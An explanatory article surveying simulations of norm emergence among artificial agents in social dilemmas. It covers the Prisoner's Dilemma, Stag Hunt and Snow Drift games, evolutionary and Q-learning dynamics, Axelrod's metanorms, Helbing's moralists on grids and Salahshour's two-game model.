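# Moral norms among artificial agents: fixed strategies, reputation, and norms given in advance

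## Norms, social dilemmas and two ways behaviour can change

Computer scientists, economists and biologists use simulations to study how self-interested agents come to follow rules such as "do not defect on someone who cooperated". Each agent is a small program that repeatedly plays a simple game with other programs and collects points. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) sorted earlier work on norm-following agents into two kinds. One kind models "norm emergence among agents with static policies (i.e., without learning)", and the other models agents that learn and have reputations. They added that nobody had yet studied social dilemmas in which a designer fixes the agents' norms in advance.

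A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. An agent with a static policy keeps the same rule for life, though its actions may vary. For example, "tit for tat" is a static policy that repeats whatever the other player did last. A population of agents with static policies changes only when policies pass to new agents by inheritance or copying, or when a mutation alters one. A learning agent changes its own policy in response to the rewards it receives. A reputation is a label on an agent, based on its past behaviour, which others can use when deciding how to treat it.

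If most agents end up cooperating, these two kinds of simulation explain it differently. With static policies, cooperation became common because uncooperative strategies left fewer copies of themselves. Learning agents that now cooperate may once have defected and stopped when defecting no longer benefited them.

### Norms, conventions and moral norms

A norm is a standard of behaviour that the members of a group largely follow and expect one another to follow. Philosophers distinguish norms of cooperation from conventions, whose standard example is driving on one side of the road. The modern analysis of conventions comes from David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis built on David Hume, who described two men in a rowing boat settling into a common stroke without ever agreeing on one. *Convention for One Thought*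 (2026) presents Lewis's central case as a game in which two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does it, but once everybody drives on the right, a driver who moves to the left gains nothing and risks a crash.

Norms of cooperation, unlike conventions, have to work against a temptation to act selfishly. Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, distinguishes conventions from social norms by the kind of game involved. Conventions solve coordination games, in which doing as others do does not clash with self-interest. A driver, for example, loses nothing by keeping to the right once the others do it. Social norms belong to "mixed-motive" games, in which the players' interests conflict although they could all gain by working together. In such a game, a player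 can lose points every time it refrains from defecting on a cooperator. A moral norm requires an agent to act for others or for fairness, even though this may leave the agent worse off.

Researchers use "moral norm" and "social norm" in different ways, and some of these differences cause confusion. *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (Cordova, Taverner and colleagues, 2024) uses "moral norm" for a rule that an agent imposes on itself, whether or not anyone else shares it. For Bicchieri, people follow a social norm only while they expect enough others to do so, whereas a moral rule need not depend on such expectations. To tell the two apart, she asks whether a habitual truth-teller would continue to tell the truth in a world of systematic liars. Researchers on reputation use "social norm" more narrowly, to mean the rule by which observers decide whether an action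 earns someone a good or bad reputation.

The part of the definition about expectations is hard to apply to simulations. A program that always plays tit for tat has no expectations of others, and a simple learning agent stores little besides estimates of reward. Yet Bicchieri argues that behaviour alone cannot identify a norm, since a shared standard of fairness would then look no different from everybody brushing their teeth in the morning. When modellers report norm emergence, they usually mean that a pattern of behaviour has spread through a population without a central authority imposing it, which is a weaker finding than the word "norm" suggests. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, also warn against confusing norms with social preferences, meaning stable dispositions towards a principle that comes from outside the group. A single agent with a built-in taste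 for fairness has a social preference, but whether a norm exists depends on the other agents.

Research on how norms emerge among artificial agents is a few decades old at most. Cordova and colleagues searched in March 2024 for papers from 2005 onwards, found 304, and kept 39 after removing duplicates, off-topic papers and older ones with few citations. They excluded studies of norms that people or institutions had set beforehand, unless the studies also analysed how norms arise from interaction.

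### Three games and two motives

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent is tempted to act selfishly, although all do better if all cooperate. In the best known, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Tennant and colleagues used, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 1.

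If the other player cooperates, defecting raises a player's payoff from 3 to 4, which gives a motive of greed. If the other player defects, defecting brings 2 and cooperating only 1, which gives a motive of fear. Both motives favour defecting, so two players who follow them get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Each of the other two games in the 2023 study removes one motive. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also known as Chicken, somebody has to do an unpleasant job, and everyone suffers most if nobody does. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone.

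| Payoff to one player | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Motive to defect | greed and fear | greed | fear |

Let *q* be the probability that the other player cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* on average, and defecting earns 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 2*q*. Defecting is therefore better by exactly one point, whatever the value of *q*. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 1 + 4*q* and defecting earns 2 + 2*q*, so cooperating is better when *q* is greater than one half. The Volunteer's Dilemma swaps these two payoffs, so cooperating, which here means volunteering, is better only when *q* is less than one half.

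Whether all three games count as dilemmas depends on the definition. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024) report in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* that the psychologist Robyn Dawes required defection to be the better choice whatever the other player does. Only the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition. Much of the later literature follows Wim Liebrand's looser 1983 definition, under which cooperation is not always the better choice, each player prefers the other not to defect, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. All three games fit this definition.

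Bicchieri also claims that a social norm turns a mixed-motive game into a coordination game when people expect each other to follow it. Suppose that a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs minds defecting on a cooperator as much as losing 2 points. The payoff for doing so falls from 4 to 2, so cooperating with a cooperator, at 3, is now the better reply. Defecting on a defector still beats cooperating with one, by 2 to 1. The norm has removed greed as a reason to defect but not fear, and the players in effect face a Stag Hunt. On this view, trust remains a problem even when every player has internalised the norm, because each still has to expect the other to comply.

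Games played once are easy to analyse, but repetition makes them harder because players can punish or reward each other's earlier actions. A repeated dilemma has many equilibria (combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone), and Fatima and colleagues point out that classical game theory does not determine which one the players will reach, or how. Researchers therefore turned to models in which behaviour changes step by step.

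### Selection among inherited strategies

In evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, agents play strategies they inherit rather than reasoning about what to do. Agents meet in pairs, and the payoffs an agent collects determine its fitness, which is the number of copies of its strategy in the next generation. The new generation then plays in the same way, except that mutation occasionally replaces an inherited strategy with a different one.

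The simplest mathematical form is the replicator equation:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \phi)$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of the population that plays strategy *i*, $f_i$ is that strategy's average payoff, $\phi$ is the average payoff of the whole population, and the dot stands for the rate of change over time. A strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less.

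Under the 2023 payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, if a share *x* of the agents always cooperate, the others always defect, and everyone meets everyone else equally often, a cooperator earns 1 + 2*x* and a defector 2 + 2*x*. The population average is 2 + *x*. According to the equation, the share of cooperators then changes at a rate of −*x*(1 − *x*), which is negative for every mixture. Cooperators die out, and the average payoff falls from nearly 3 to 2. No agent changes its behaviour during this process; the population changes because defectors reproduce faster than cooperators.

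The same calculation gives different results for the other games. In the Stag Hunt, cooperators increase if they make up more than half of the population and decline if they make up less, so the outcome depends on their initial share. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors.

The replicator equation describes an infinitely large population without mutation. Simulations have finite populations, where chance also affects the outcome, and they need an explicit rule for who replaces whom. In the Moran process, a common choice, one agent reproduces at each step, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces another agent, so the population size stays constant. Under any of these rules, selection in a well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma between plain cooperators and plain defectors favours the defectors. Fatima and colleagues therefore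 devote much of their survey to mechanisms that can sustain cooperation, among them kinship, repeated meetings, punishment, reputation, and networks in which agents meet only their neighbours. A study with static policies largely tests whether such a mechanism is enough.

### Learning within one agent's life

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, observes the numerical reward each one brings, and shifts towards those that brought high rewards. It doesn't need to know the other player's payoffs or strategy. Many simulations of social dilemmas use Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan set out in 1992.

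A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one number for every combination of a state (the situation it observes) and an action. The number, the Q-value, is its current estimate of how much reward will follow, now and later, if it takes that action in that state and acts as well as it can afterwards. In the set-up of Tennant and colleagues the state is the pair of moves that the two players made in the previous round. That gives four states and two actions, so everything the agent has learned fits into eight numbers. After each round it revises one of them:

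$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $s$ is the state the agent was in, and $a$ the action it took there.
- $R$ is the reward it then received.
- $s'$ is the new state, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest Q-value among the actions available in it.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, sets how much future reward counts compared with present reward. The 2023 study used 0.90.
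- $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The 2023 study used 0.01.

The expression in square brackets is the gap between what the agent has just found and its previous estimate, and the update closes a small fraction of that gap.

Suppose all Q-values start at 0, as they did in the 2023 study, and the agent defects after a round of mutual cooperation. The other player cooperates again, so the agent earns 4. The best value in the new state is still 0, so the new estimate is 0 + 0.01 × (4 + 0.90 × 0 − 0) = 0.04. If the same thing happens again, with the next state's values still at 0, the estimate becomes 0.04 + 0.01 × (4 − 0.04) = 0.0796. Because each round changes the estimate so little, a preference takes hundreds of rounds to form.

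The discount factor can make cooperation the better choice even for a selfish learner, depending on its partner's strategy. At a discount factor of 0.90, endless mutual cooperation at 3 points a round is worth 3 / (1 − 0.90) = 30, and endless mutual defection is worth 20. If the partner cooperates until the first defection and never afterwards, defecting earns 4 points now and leads to mutual defection from then on, for a total of 4 + 0.90 × 20 = 22, so cooperation is better. But permanent defection is worth 40 against a partner that always cooperates, which makes it the better policy in that case.

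An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would keep repeating whichever action it happened to try first in each state. All the payoffs in these games are positive, so that action's Q-value would rise above 0 while the untried action's stayed at 0, and the agent would never learn what the other action was worth. Q-learning agents therefore explore by acting at random some of the time. Tennant and colleagues started their agents with entirely random play and reduced the random share steadily to zero over 10,000 rounds, so halfway through, an agent still chose at random half the time.

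Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning arrives at the best policy when a single agent learns in an unchanging environment with suitable learning rates. The proof does not carry over to two learners. As Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, each agent is part of the other's environment, so whenever one improves its policy, the other's environment changes, a problem called non-stationarity. In the Stag Hunt, for example, cooperating and defecting both earn an average of 3 a round against a partner that plays at random. If the partner starts to favour one action, matching that action becomes the better reply, but which action the partner favours depends on what the first agent has been doing. Agents also adjust slowly to these changes. At a learning rate of 0.01, an estimate keeps about 37 per cent of its weight after a hundred further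 updates, so agents spend much of their time responding to how their partners used to behave.

This makes results with learning agents sensitive to details that can seem minor, such as how fast exploration declines or how long a run lasts. Plain reinforcement learning, like plain selection, often fails to produce cooperation in these games. Fatima and colleagues find that researchers usually add another mechanism, such as reputation.

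### Copying a neighbour

Many models of selection contain no births or deaths. An agent looks at another agent, compares payoffs, and may take over the other's strategy. One widely used version is the Fermi rule, under which agent *x* adopts the strategy of agent *y* with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta(\pi_x - \pi_y)}}$$

where $\pi_x$ and $\pi_y$ are the two agents' payoffs and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. With $\beta$ = 1, an agent that earns 2 copies a neighbour that earns 3 about 73 per cent of the time, and copies one that earns 1 about 27 per cent of the time. With $\beta$ = 0 it tosses a coin.

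In the mathematics, this process is selection, since successful strategies spread at the expense of others. From the agent's side it looks like learning, since the same individual changes its behaviour because of what it saw. A model of individual learning can also resemble selection. In an old psychological model by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller, an action that brings a high reward becomes more probable the next time. Fatima and colleagues note that Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin connected a special case of this model to the replicator equation, with the probabilities in one learner's policy in place of strategy shares in a population.

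Fatima and colleagues classify imitation under evolutionary models, and there are practical reasons to do so. An imitator has to know what another agent earned, whereas a Q-learner needs only its own reward. Without mutation, an imitator can adopt only a strategy that another agent already plays. A Q-learner can find, through exploration, a policy that nobody in the population has used before. So a model in which agents copy whole strategies from each other still counts as one with static policies, because no agent works out a strategy from its own rewards.

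## Punishment among agents that do not learn: Axelrod's norms game and moralists on a grid

In a well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma, selection favours defectors partly because they go unpunished. If other agents could punish them, defecting might no longer be an advantage. But punishing usually lowers the punisher's own payoff too, and an agent that leaves it to others avoids that loss. The political scientist Axelrod (1986) built a simulation called the norms game in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* to find out whether selection can still establish a norm under these conditions.

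### Boldness and vengefulness

In the norms game, 20 agents take turns at an opportunity to defect. Each opportunity has a number *S*, drawn at random between 0 and 1, which is the chance that each of the other agents will see a defection. If the agent defects, it gains 3 points and each of the other 19 loses 1. If it cooperates, nobody's score changes. Any agent that sees a defection can punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. Without punishment, every agent gains by defecting, but if all 20 defect in a round, each ends up with 3 − 19 = −16 points.

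Every agent inherits two numbers, boldness and vengefulness. An agent defects whenever its boldness is higher than *S*. Its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. Each number takes one of eight values from 0 to 1, in steps of 1/7, so there are 64 possible strategies.

Suppose that an agent with a boldness of 2/7, or about 0.29, gets an opportunity at which *S* is 0.2. Its boldness is higher, so it defects. If the others have an average vengefulness *V* of 0.5, each of them sees and punishes the defection with a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The agent can therefore expect 1.9 punishments, which cost it 17.1 points, and its expected payoff is 3 − 17.1 = −14.1. In general, the expected payoff from a defection is

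$$3 - 9 \times 19 \times S V = 3 - 171\,SV$$

Selection depends on how agents' scores compare, so the other agents' losses also matter. Each of them loses 1 point from the defection and, on average, another 2*SV* points from punishing it. The defector's lead over them therefore changes by 4 − 169*SV*, which is −12.9 in the example. If nobody punishes, each defection increases the lead by 4 points.

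After four rounds a new generation replaces the old one. An agent whose total score is at least one standard deviation above the average leaves two offspring, an agent at least one standard deviation below it leaves none, and everyone else leaves one. Axelrod did not specify how he kept the population at exactly 20. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* and removed or duplicated agents at random where necessary. The program stores each trait as three binary digits, and every digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping when an agent reproduces, which averages slightly more than one mutation per generation in the whole population.

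### Why the norm collapses

Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each. The runs ended in three completely different ways. But he concluded that over time the population would mostly have very high boldness and very low vengefulness, a state in which the norm against defecting has collapsed.

When traits start out random, defecting is dangerous and selection favours timid agents. But vengeful agents lose 2 points each time they punish, while forgiving agents benefit just as much from the caution that punishment produces, so vengefulness tends to decline. Once it averages 1/7, a defector gains relative to the others whenever *S* is below about 0.17, and the advantage of boldness grows as vengefulness falls further.

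Punishing can help an agent, because the agent loses only 2 points while its target loses 9, and selection depends on relative success. But Galan and Izquierdo point out that this advantage disappears when there are many defectors to punish, because the punisher alone loses 2 points for each one.

The difficulty extends beyond Axelrod's payoffs. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that individuals who punish defectors provide a public good, which cooperators who do not punish can exploit. These cooperators are called second-order free-riders, to distinguish them from ordinary free-riders, who take the benefits of cooperation without contributing.

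### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about how agents follow another norm. It requires agents to punish anyone who sees a defection and does not punish the defector. Each of the 18 agents other than the defector and the onlooker notices the onlooker's failure with probability *S*, the same as for the defection itself, and then punishes the onlooker with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. This metapunishment, like the original punishment, takes 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the target.

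An onlooker that punishes a defection still loses 2 points, but one that does nothing can now expect to lose 9 × 18 × *SV* = 162*SV* points. With *S* at 0.2 and *V* at 0.5, as before, that is 16.2 points, so the onlooker does much better by punishing. In the original game, the same onlooker would have saved 2 points by doing nothing. The incentive to punish still depends on how vengeful the others are. If *SV* is below 1/81, or about 0.012, an onlooker loses less by ignoring the defection, even with metanorms.

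Agents also lose points when they metapunish. They cannot be strict with defectors and leave the metapunishing to others, because one inherited number, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment.

The norm was clearly in place in all five of Axelrod's runs with metanorms, which again lasted 100 generations each. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defections if the population's starting conditions are favourable enough.

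### A million generations instead of a hundred

Galan and Izquierdo ran each version of the game 1,000 times, for up to a million generations with Axelrod's parameters and up to 200,000 with other settings.

| Version | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Norms game, Axelrod's parameters | Collapsed in almost all runs |
| Metanorms, after 100 generations | In place in almost all runs |
| Metanorms, over the long run | Usually collapsed |
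| Metanorms, mutation rate cut from 0.01 to 0.001 | Collapsed much sooner, and more lastingly |
| Metanorms, metapunishment a tenth as severe and as costly | Collapsed quickly and stayed collapsed |
| Metanorms, gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | In place in almost all runs |

Axelrod's conclusion about the plain norms game therefore held, on much better evidence than his own five runs, but his result for metanorms held only for about as long as he had run the model. Galan and Izquierdo do not criticize him for this, since nobody had the computing power for such an analysis in 1986.

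To find out why the norm collapses, they analysed a simplified version in which boldness and vengefulness can take any value between 0 and 1. It has two stable states. In one, everybody has a boldness of 1 and a vengefulness of 0. In the other, everybody has a vengefulness of 1 and a boldness of 4/169, or about 0.024. This is the value of *S* at which a defector's lead, 4 − 169*SV*, falls to zero when *V* is 1.

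The second state is fragile because its agents defect only when hardly anyone will see them. An agent that ignores such a defection is just as unlikely to be seen, so it often loses less by risking metapunishment than it would by punishing. If boldness drops a little below the stable value, forgiving agents do better, vengefulness falls, and bold agents eventually do well again.

In the simulation, there are often no defections at this stage. All agents then have the same score regardless of how vengeful they are, so vengefulness drifts at random as some agents happen to leave more descendants than others. If it has drifted low enough by the time an agent defects, selection pushes the population towards collapse. A high mutation rate delays this because new bold agents keep appearing, and each defection makes vengefulness an advantage again before it has drifted far.

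The same mechanism explains why a larger temptation helped the norm. When defecting brings 10 points, the stable boldness rises to 11/169, or about 0.065. Agents then defect at a higher risk of being seen, so onlookers who don't punish get caught more often and vengefulness stays high. A norm that agents regularly break can be easier to maintain than one they almost never break, at least if the same agents punish and metapunish.

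Galan and Izquierdo also regard the original payoffs as extreme. In a single round, an agent can gain 3 points by defecting but lose 171 to punishment and 3,078 to metapunishment. They quote Yamagishi and Takahashi's remark that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting, but seldom at colleagues who failed to complain about the lateness. They therefore tried the milder metapunishment, and the stable state of low boldness and high vengefulness disappeared.

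The result also depended on the rule for selecting which agents reproduce. Galan and Izquierdo tried three other rules that also give the most successful agents the best chance of reproducing. In one, two agents are drawn at random and the one with the higher score reproduces. With this rule, the norm collapsed quickly, and the long-run probability of finding it collapsed was close to one. All four rules are equally consistent with a verbal description of the theory, in which successful strategies spread. Axelrod's simulation therefore shows that metanorms can sustain cooperation for a time, and perhaps for long periods if people often break the norm and others punish lapses severely. It does not establish that they sustain cooperation in general.

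One might object that a model's millionth generation has little to do with any real society, whose circumstances would have changed long before then. Galan and Izquierdo reply that nobody knows how much real time a generation represents, and that whether metanorms prevent collapse or only delay it is a question about the long run.

### Moralists and their neighbours

In both of Axelrod's games, everybody can observe and punish everybody else. In *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011) instead placed 50 agents on networks, where agents can punish only those they are linked to and a metapunisher needs links to both the defector and the onlooker. According to their mathematical analysis, a stable state with the norm in place becomes more likely as the number of groups of three agents who are all linked to one another grows, if the average number of links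 stays the same. Adding links without adding such groups makes it less likely.

Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, found that local interaction can also sustain punishment without any metanorm. They used a public goods game in which each member of a group of five can put 1 point into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a "synergy factor" *r* and divided equally among all five, including those who contributed nothing. If *r* is 4.4, a contributor gets back only 0.88 of its point, a loss of 0.12, but the group as a whole gains 3.4.

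The agents have four fixed strategies.

| Strategy | Contributes | Punishes those who do not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | yes | no |
| Moralist | yes | yes |
| Defector | no | no |
| Immoralist | no | yes |

Helbing and colleagues use the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gas emissions as an example. Moralists are like countries that meet the emission standards and press others to do so, for instance with embargoes. Immoralists are like countries that press others in the same way but don't meet the standards themselves.

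Let $n_c$ be the number of an agent's four partners who contribute, $n_p$ the number who punish and $n_d$ the number who do not contribute. With a punishment fine *f* and a punishment cost *c*, a cooperator and a defector earn

$$P_C = \frac{r(n_c + 1)}{5} - 1 \qquad\qquad P_D = \frac{r\,n_c}{5} - \frac{f\,n_p}{4}$$

A moralist earns $P_C - c\,n_d/4$, and an immoralist earns $P_D - c\,n_d/4$. Immoralists give up some of their payoff to punish, and they are also fined by moralists and by other immoralists.

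The agents live on a square grid whose opposite edges join, and all four strategies start out equally common and randomly scattered. Each agent plays in five groups, one centred on itself and one on each of its four nearest neighbours. The program repeatedly picks an agent and one of its neighbours at random, and the neighbour copies the agent's strategy with a probability given by the Fermi rule, at a selection strength of 2.

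If everyone mixed with everyone else, defectors would win. Cooperators would displace the moralists, whose punishing they need for their own survival, and then lose to the defectors. On the grid, a run with *r* = 4.4 and both fine and cost at 0.1 went differently:

- After 10 iterations (in each of which every agent has on average one chance to pass on its strategy), defectors were the most common.
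- After 100 iterations immoralists had almost disappeared. Cooperators, who earn a lot when they are next to each other, were now the most common.
- By 500 iterations cooperators and moralists had formed separate clusters, with defectors between them.
- By 2,000 iterations the cooperators were extinct, and moralists made up a large majority, with a few defectors among them.

The fine alone cannot explain this result. A defector among four moralists pays a fine of 0.1 but saves the 0.12 it would have lost by contributing, so defecting is still slightly more profitable with the same partners. But few defectors have four moralists as partners. A moralist whose four partners all contribute earns 3.4 points from the group, whereas a defector whose partners are one moralist and three defectors earns about 0.86.

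Clusters also solve the moralists' problem with second-order free-riders. Inside a cluster without defectors, moralists have nobody to punish and earn as much as cooperators. Neighbours then copy each other more or less at random, and small mixed clusters soon consist of only one strategy. After that, moralists and cooperators hardly compete directly. Each competes with defectors at the borders of its own clusters, and moralists do better there if the fine is high enough relative to the cost of punishing. Defectors take territory from the cooperators and then lose it to the moralists.

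If the fine is so high that defectors die out early, the remaining moralists and cooperators have equal payoffs and seem to coexist. Helbing and colleagues found that moralists still win, because they are already in the majority when the defectors disappear, but some simulations took up to 10 million iterations. Occasional mutations speed this up by creating new defectors, against which moralists again have the advantage.

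### Which costs and fines favour moralists

The outcome depends on the synergy factor, the fine and the cost. Defectors eliminate everyone else if both the synergy factor and the ratio of fine to cost are low. At any cost, only moralists survive if the fine is high enough, and the ratio of fine to cost this requires falls as the synergy factor rises. Between these extremes, two strategies can coexist. With a synergy factor (*r*) of 3.5 and a cost of 0.2, for example, moralists and defectors shared the grid at fines of 0.25 and 0.4. When Helbing and colleagues kept *r* at 4.4 and the fine at 0.1 but raised the cost from 0.1 to 0.3, cooperators and defectors survived instead of moralists.

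*Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) gives more precise thresholds for a simpler model with cooperators, defectors and one type of punisher at a time. On its grid, cooperators can survive without any punishment if *r* is above 3.74, and they drive out the defectors above 5.49. The punishment thresholds are for *r* = 3.8, where cooperators barely survive without punishment. With moralists as the punishers and a cost of 0.1, a very small fine changes little. Beyond a certain fine, moralists suddenly replace the cooperators. As the fine rises further, defectors become rarer until they vanish at a fine of about 0.326.

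Immoralists need much lower costs to survive. In the model with all four strategies, they survived only in a small range of settings, for instance with *r* = 3.5, a fine of 0.12 and a cost of 0.005. With those settings, immoralists and moralists together had eliminated the defectors after 12,000 iterations. Immoralists need moralists nearby to exploit, and moralists benefit because immoralists also punish defectors.

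When immoralists are the only punishers and *r* is 3.8, punishment makes a difference only if it costs less than 0.095. Higher fines can then be counterproductive, because immoralists also fine each other. At a cost of 0.01, plain defectors return once the fine exceeds about 2.17. Above about 3.88, immoralists disappear and the grid looks as it would without punishment.

Moralists also displaced cooperators in groups of up to 25 agents, and the results were similar on random networks in which each agent has four neighbours. But Helbing and colleagues expect all agents to defect if every agent interacts with every other. They suggest that communities above a certain size therefore need institutions such as laws and police.

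### What the norm is, and who put it there

For Axelrod, a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and are often punished when others see them act differently. A norm is therefore a matter of degree and belongs to a population. In his game, it consists of low boldness and high vengefulness across the 20 agents. The two traits are separate, so an agent can be both vengeful and bold, and mutation can change one trait without the other. On the grid, the norm is a single strategy, that of the moralists, who both contribute and punish. An agent that copies a moralist adopts both behaviors, so the norm spreads as far as the moralists do.

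*Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems* distinguishes norms that a designer works out before the agents start from norms that arise while they interact, and counts Axelrod among the pioneers of research on the second kind. The norm in his model does spread through interaction, but he chose its content himself. His agents can punish only defection and, with metanorms, the failure to punish it. In Helbing and colleagues' model, punishers can likewise fine only those who do not contribute. Neither population could have established a norm against cooperating, although people in experiments sometimes punish high contributors. Helbing and colleagues mention strategies that punish cooperators as a possible extension.

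The modellers' choices also affect whether the norm survives. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that it could last in Axelrod's game if agents inherited the readiness to punish separately from the readiness to metapunish, since those who obeyed the norm without enforcing it would do better. The simulations test only whether a population takes up a norm that the designers have already put among the options. The agents never have to work out what the norm forbids, unlike some learning agents in later studies, which do so by observing whom others punish.

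## Salahshour's two-game model: moral norms from inherited strategies

In Salahshour's (2022) *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms of cooperation*, agents play two games in a row and cannot punish anyone. Their strategies for the second game may favour those who cooperated in the first, favour those who defected, or ignore the difference. The model therefore avoids the bias built into Axelrod's game and Helbing and colleagues' grid, where agents could punish defectors but not cooperators. Tennant and colleagues cite this paper as their example of research on agents with static policies.

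According to the Max Planck Society's *Moral behaviour pays off*, Salahshour wanted to know why some norms, such as "help others", demand sacrifice, while others, such as dress codes, seem to have little to do with selfishness. He argues that a rule for treating cooperators well can spread because it helps agents coordinate, and that cooperation spreads with it.

### Eight inherited strategies

In every time step, the program pairs the agents at random. Each pair first plays a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The pair then plays a second game, which Salahshour calls game B, with two moves, "up" and "down".

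Three letters describe a strategy. The first is the agent's move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, C or D. The second is its move in game B if the opponent cooperated, and the third is its move if the opponent defected.

| Strategy | In the Prisoner's Dilemma | In game B, with a cooperator | In game B, with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuu | cooperates | up | up |
| Cud | cooperates | up | down |
| Cdu | cooperates | down | up |
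| Cdd | cooperates | down | down |
| Duu | defects | up | up |
| Dud | defects | up | down |
| Ddu | defects | down | up |
| Ddd | defects | down | down |

Agents reproduce with a probability proportional to their payoff from both games. An offspring inherits its parent's strategy, but with a small probability, usually 0.005, it instead gets one of the other seven strategies at random.

Salahshour also built two variants. In one, the agents sit on a square grid, and each plays both games with its four neighbours. Each agent then copies one neighbour's strategy or keeps its own, again with probabilities proportional to payoff. In the other, agents play game B with a new partner whose first game they have not seen. They rely on the partner's reputation as a cooperator or a defector, which is wrong with probability *η*. If *η* is 0, this variant is mathematically equivalent to the original.

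### When the first game can affect the second

If game B is another Prisoner's Dilemma, the link between the games makes no difference. Defection earns more against every opponent, so an agent that cooperates in game B to reward cooperators loses points each time. Selection removes such agents, so cooperators get nothing back for their sacrifice and defectors take over.

Salahshour therefore concentrated on games in which the best move depends on what the opponent does.

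| Payoff to one agent | Snow Drift | Battle of the Sexes | Leader | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play down | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| It plays up, the other down | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| It plays down, the other up | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both play up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Snow Drift game is the Volunteer's Dilemma with a different name and slightly different payoffs. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* describes two people stuck in their car because a snowdrift has blocked the road. Each can get out and shovel (down) or stay inside (up). Suppose getting home is worth 5 points to each person, and the effort of clearing the road takes away 4 points, split between them if both shovel. This gives the payoffs in the table.

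Each of them wants to do the opposite of what the other does, which makes this an anti-coordination game. Salahshour calls shovelling the soft move and staying in the car the hard move. If the two have no way of deciding who shovels, the equilibrium is for each to shovel with probability one third. Nobody then shovels in four out of nine encounters, and the average payoff is only 5/3. But if one of them cooperated earlier and the other defected, they could use that difference to decide who shovels.

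Consider a Cuu agent and a Ddu agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the cooperator earns 0 and the defector 5. In the Snow Drift game the defector shovels, so the cooperator earns 5 and the defector 1, for totals of 5 and 6. If the cooperator had defected instead, its opponent would have played up. The best it could then have done was to shovel, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2. Neither agent can gain by switching strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium with cooperation in it. In general, one exists if

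$$P - S < T_B - S_B$$

The left side is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, which is the payoff when both defect (*P*) minus the payoff of a lone cooperator (*S*). The right side is the hard player's payoff ($T_B$) minus the soft player's ($S_B$) when their moves differ, which Salahshour calls the coordination asymmetry. With his payoffs, the loss is 1 − 0 = 1 and the asymmetry is 5 − 1 = 4, so the condition holds easily.

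The Stag Hunt is a coordination game, and here the condition is

$$P - S < R_B - P_B$$

where $R_B$ is the payoff when both play down and $P_B$ the payoff when both play up. The right-hand side is what each player loses if the pair ends up in the worse of the two equilibria. It is 5 − 1 = 4, so the condition again reads 1 < 4. Cooperators can survive here if defectors play down with them but up with other defectors.

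*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) analyses a related norm, following a signal in the game of Chicken, and finds that harder coordination problems limit how much cooperation is rational. In Salahshour's model, the signal is the opponent's first move, and agents sacrifice some payoff to send the favourable signal by cooperating.

### How the norm evolves

The Snow Drift game supports cooperation better than the Stag Hunt, although the two conditions suggest that they should support it equally well. Salahshour calculated where the population ends up when it starts from each of ten million random mixtures of the eight strategies. With the Snow Drift game, the Battle of the Sexes or Leader as game B, a wide range of starting points led to a cooperative state. With the Stag Hunt, only a narrow range did, and a population that started with equal shares of all eight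 strategies always ended up defecting.

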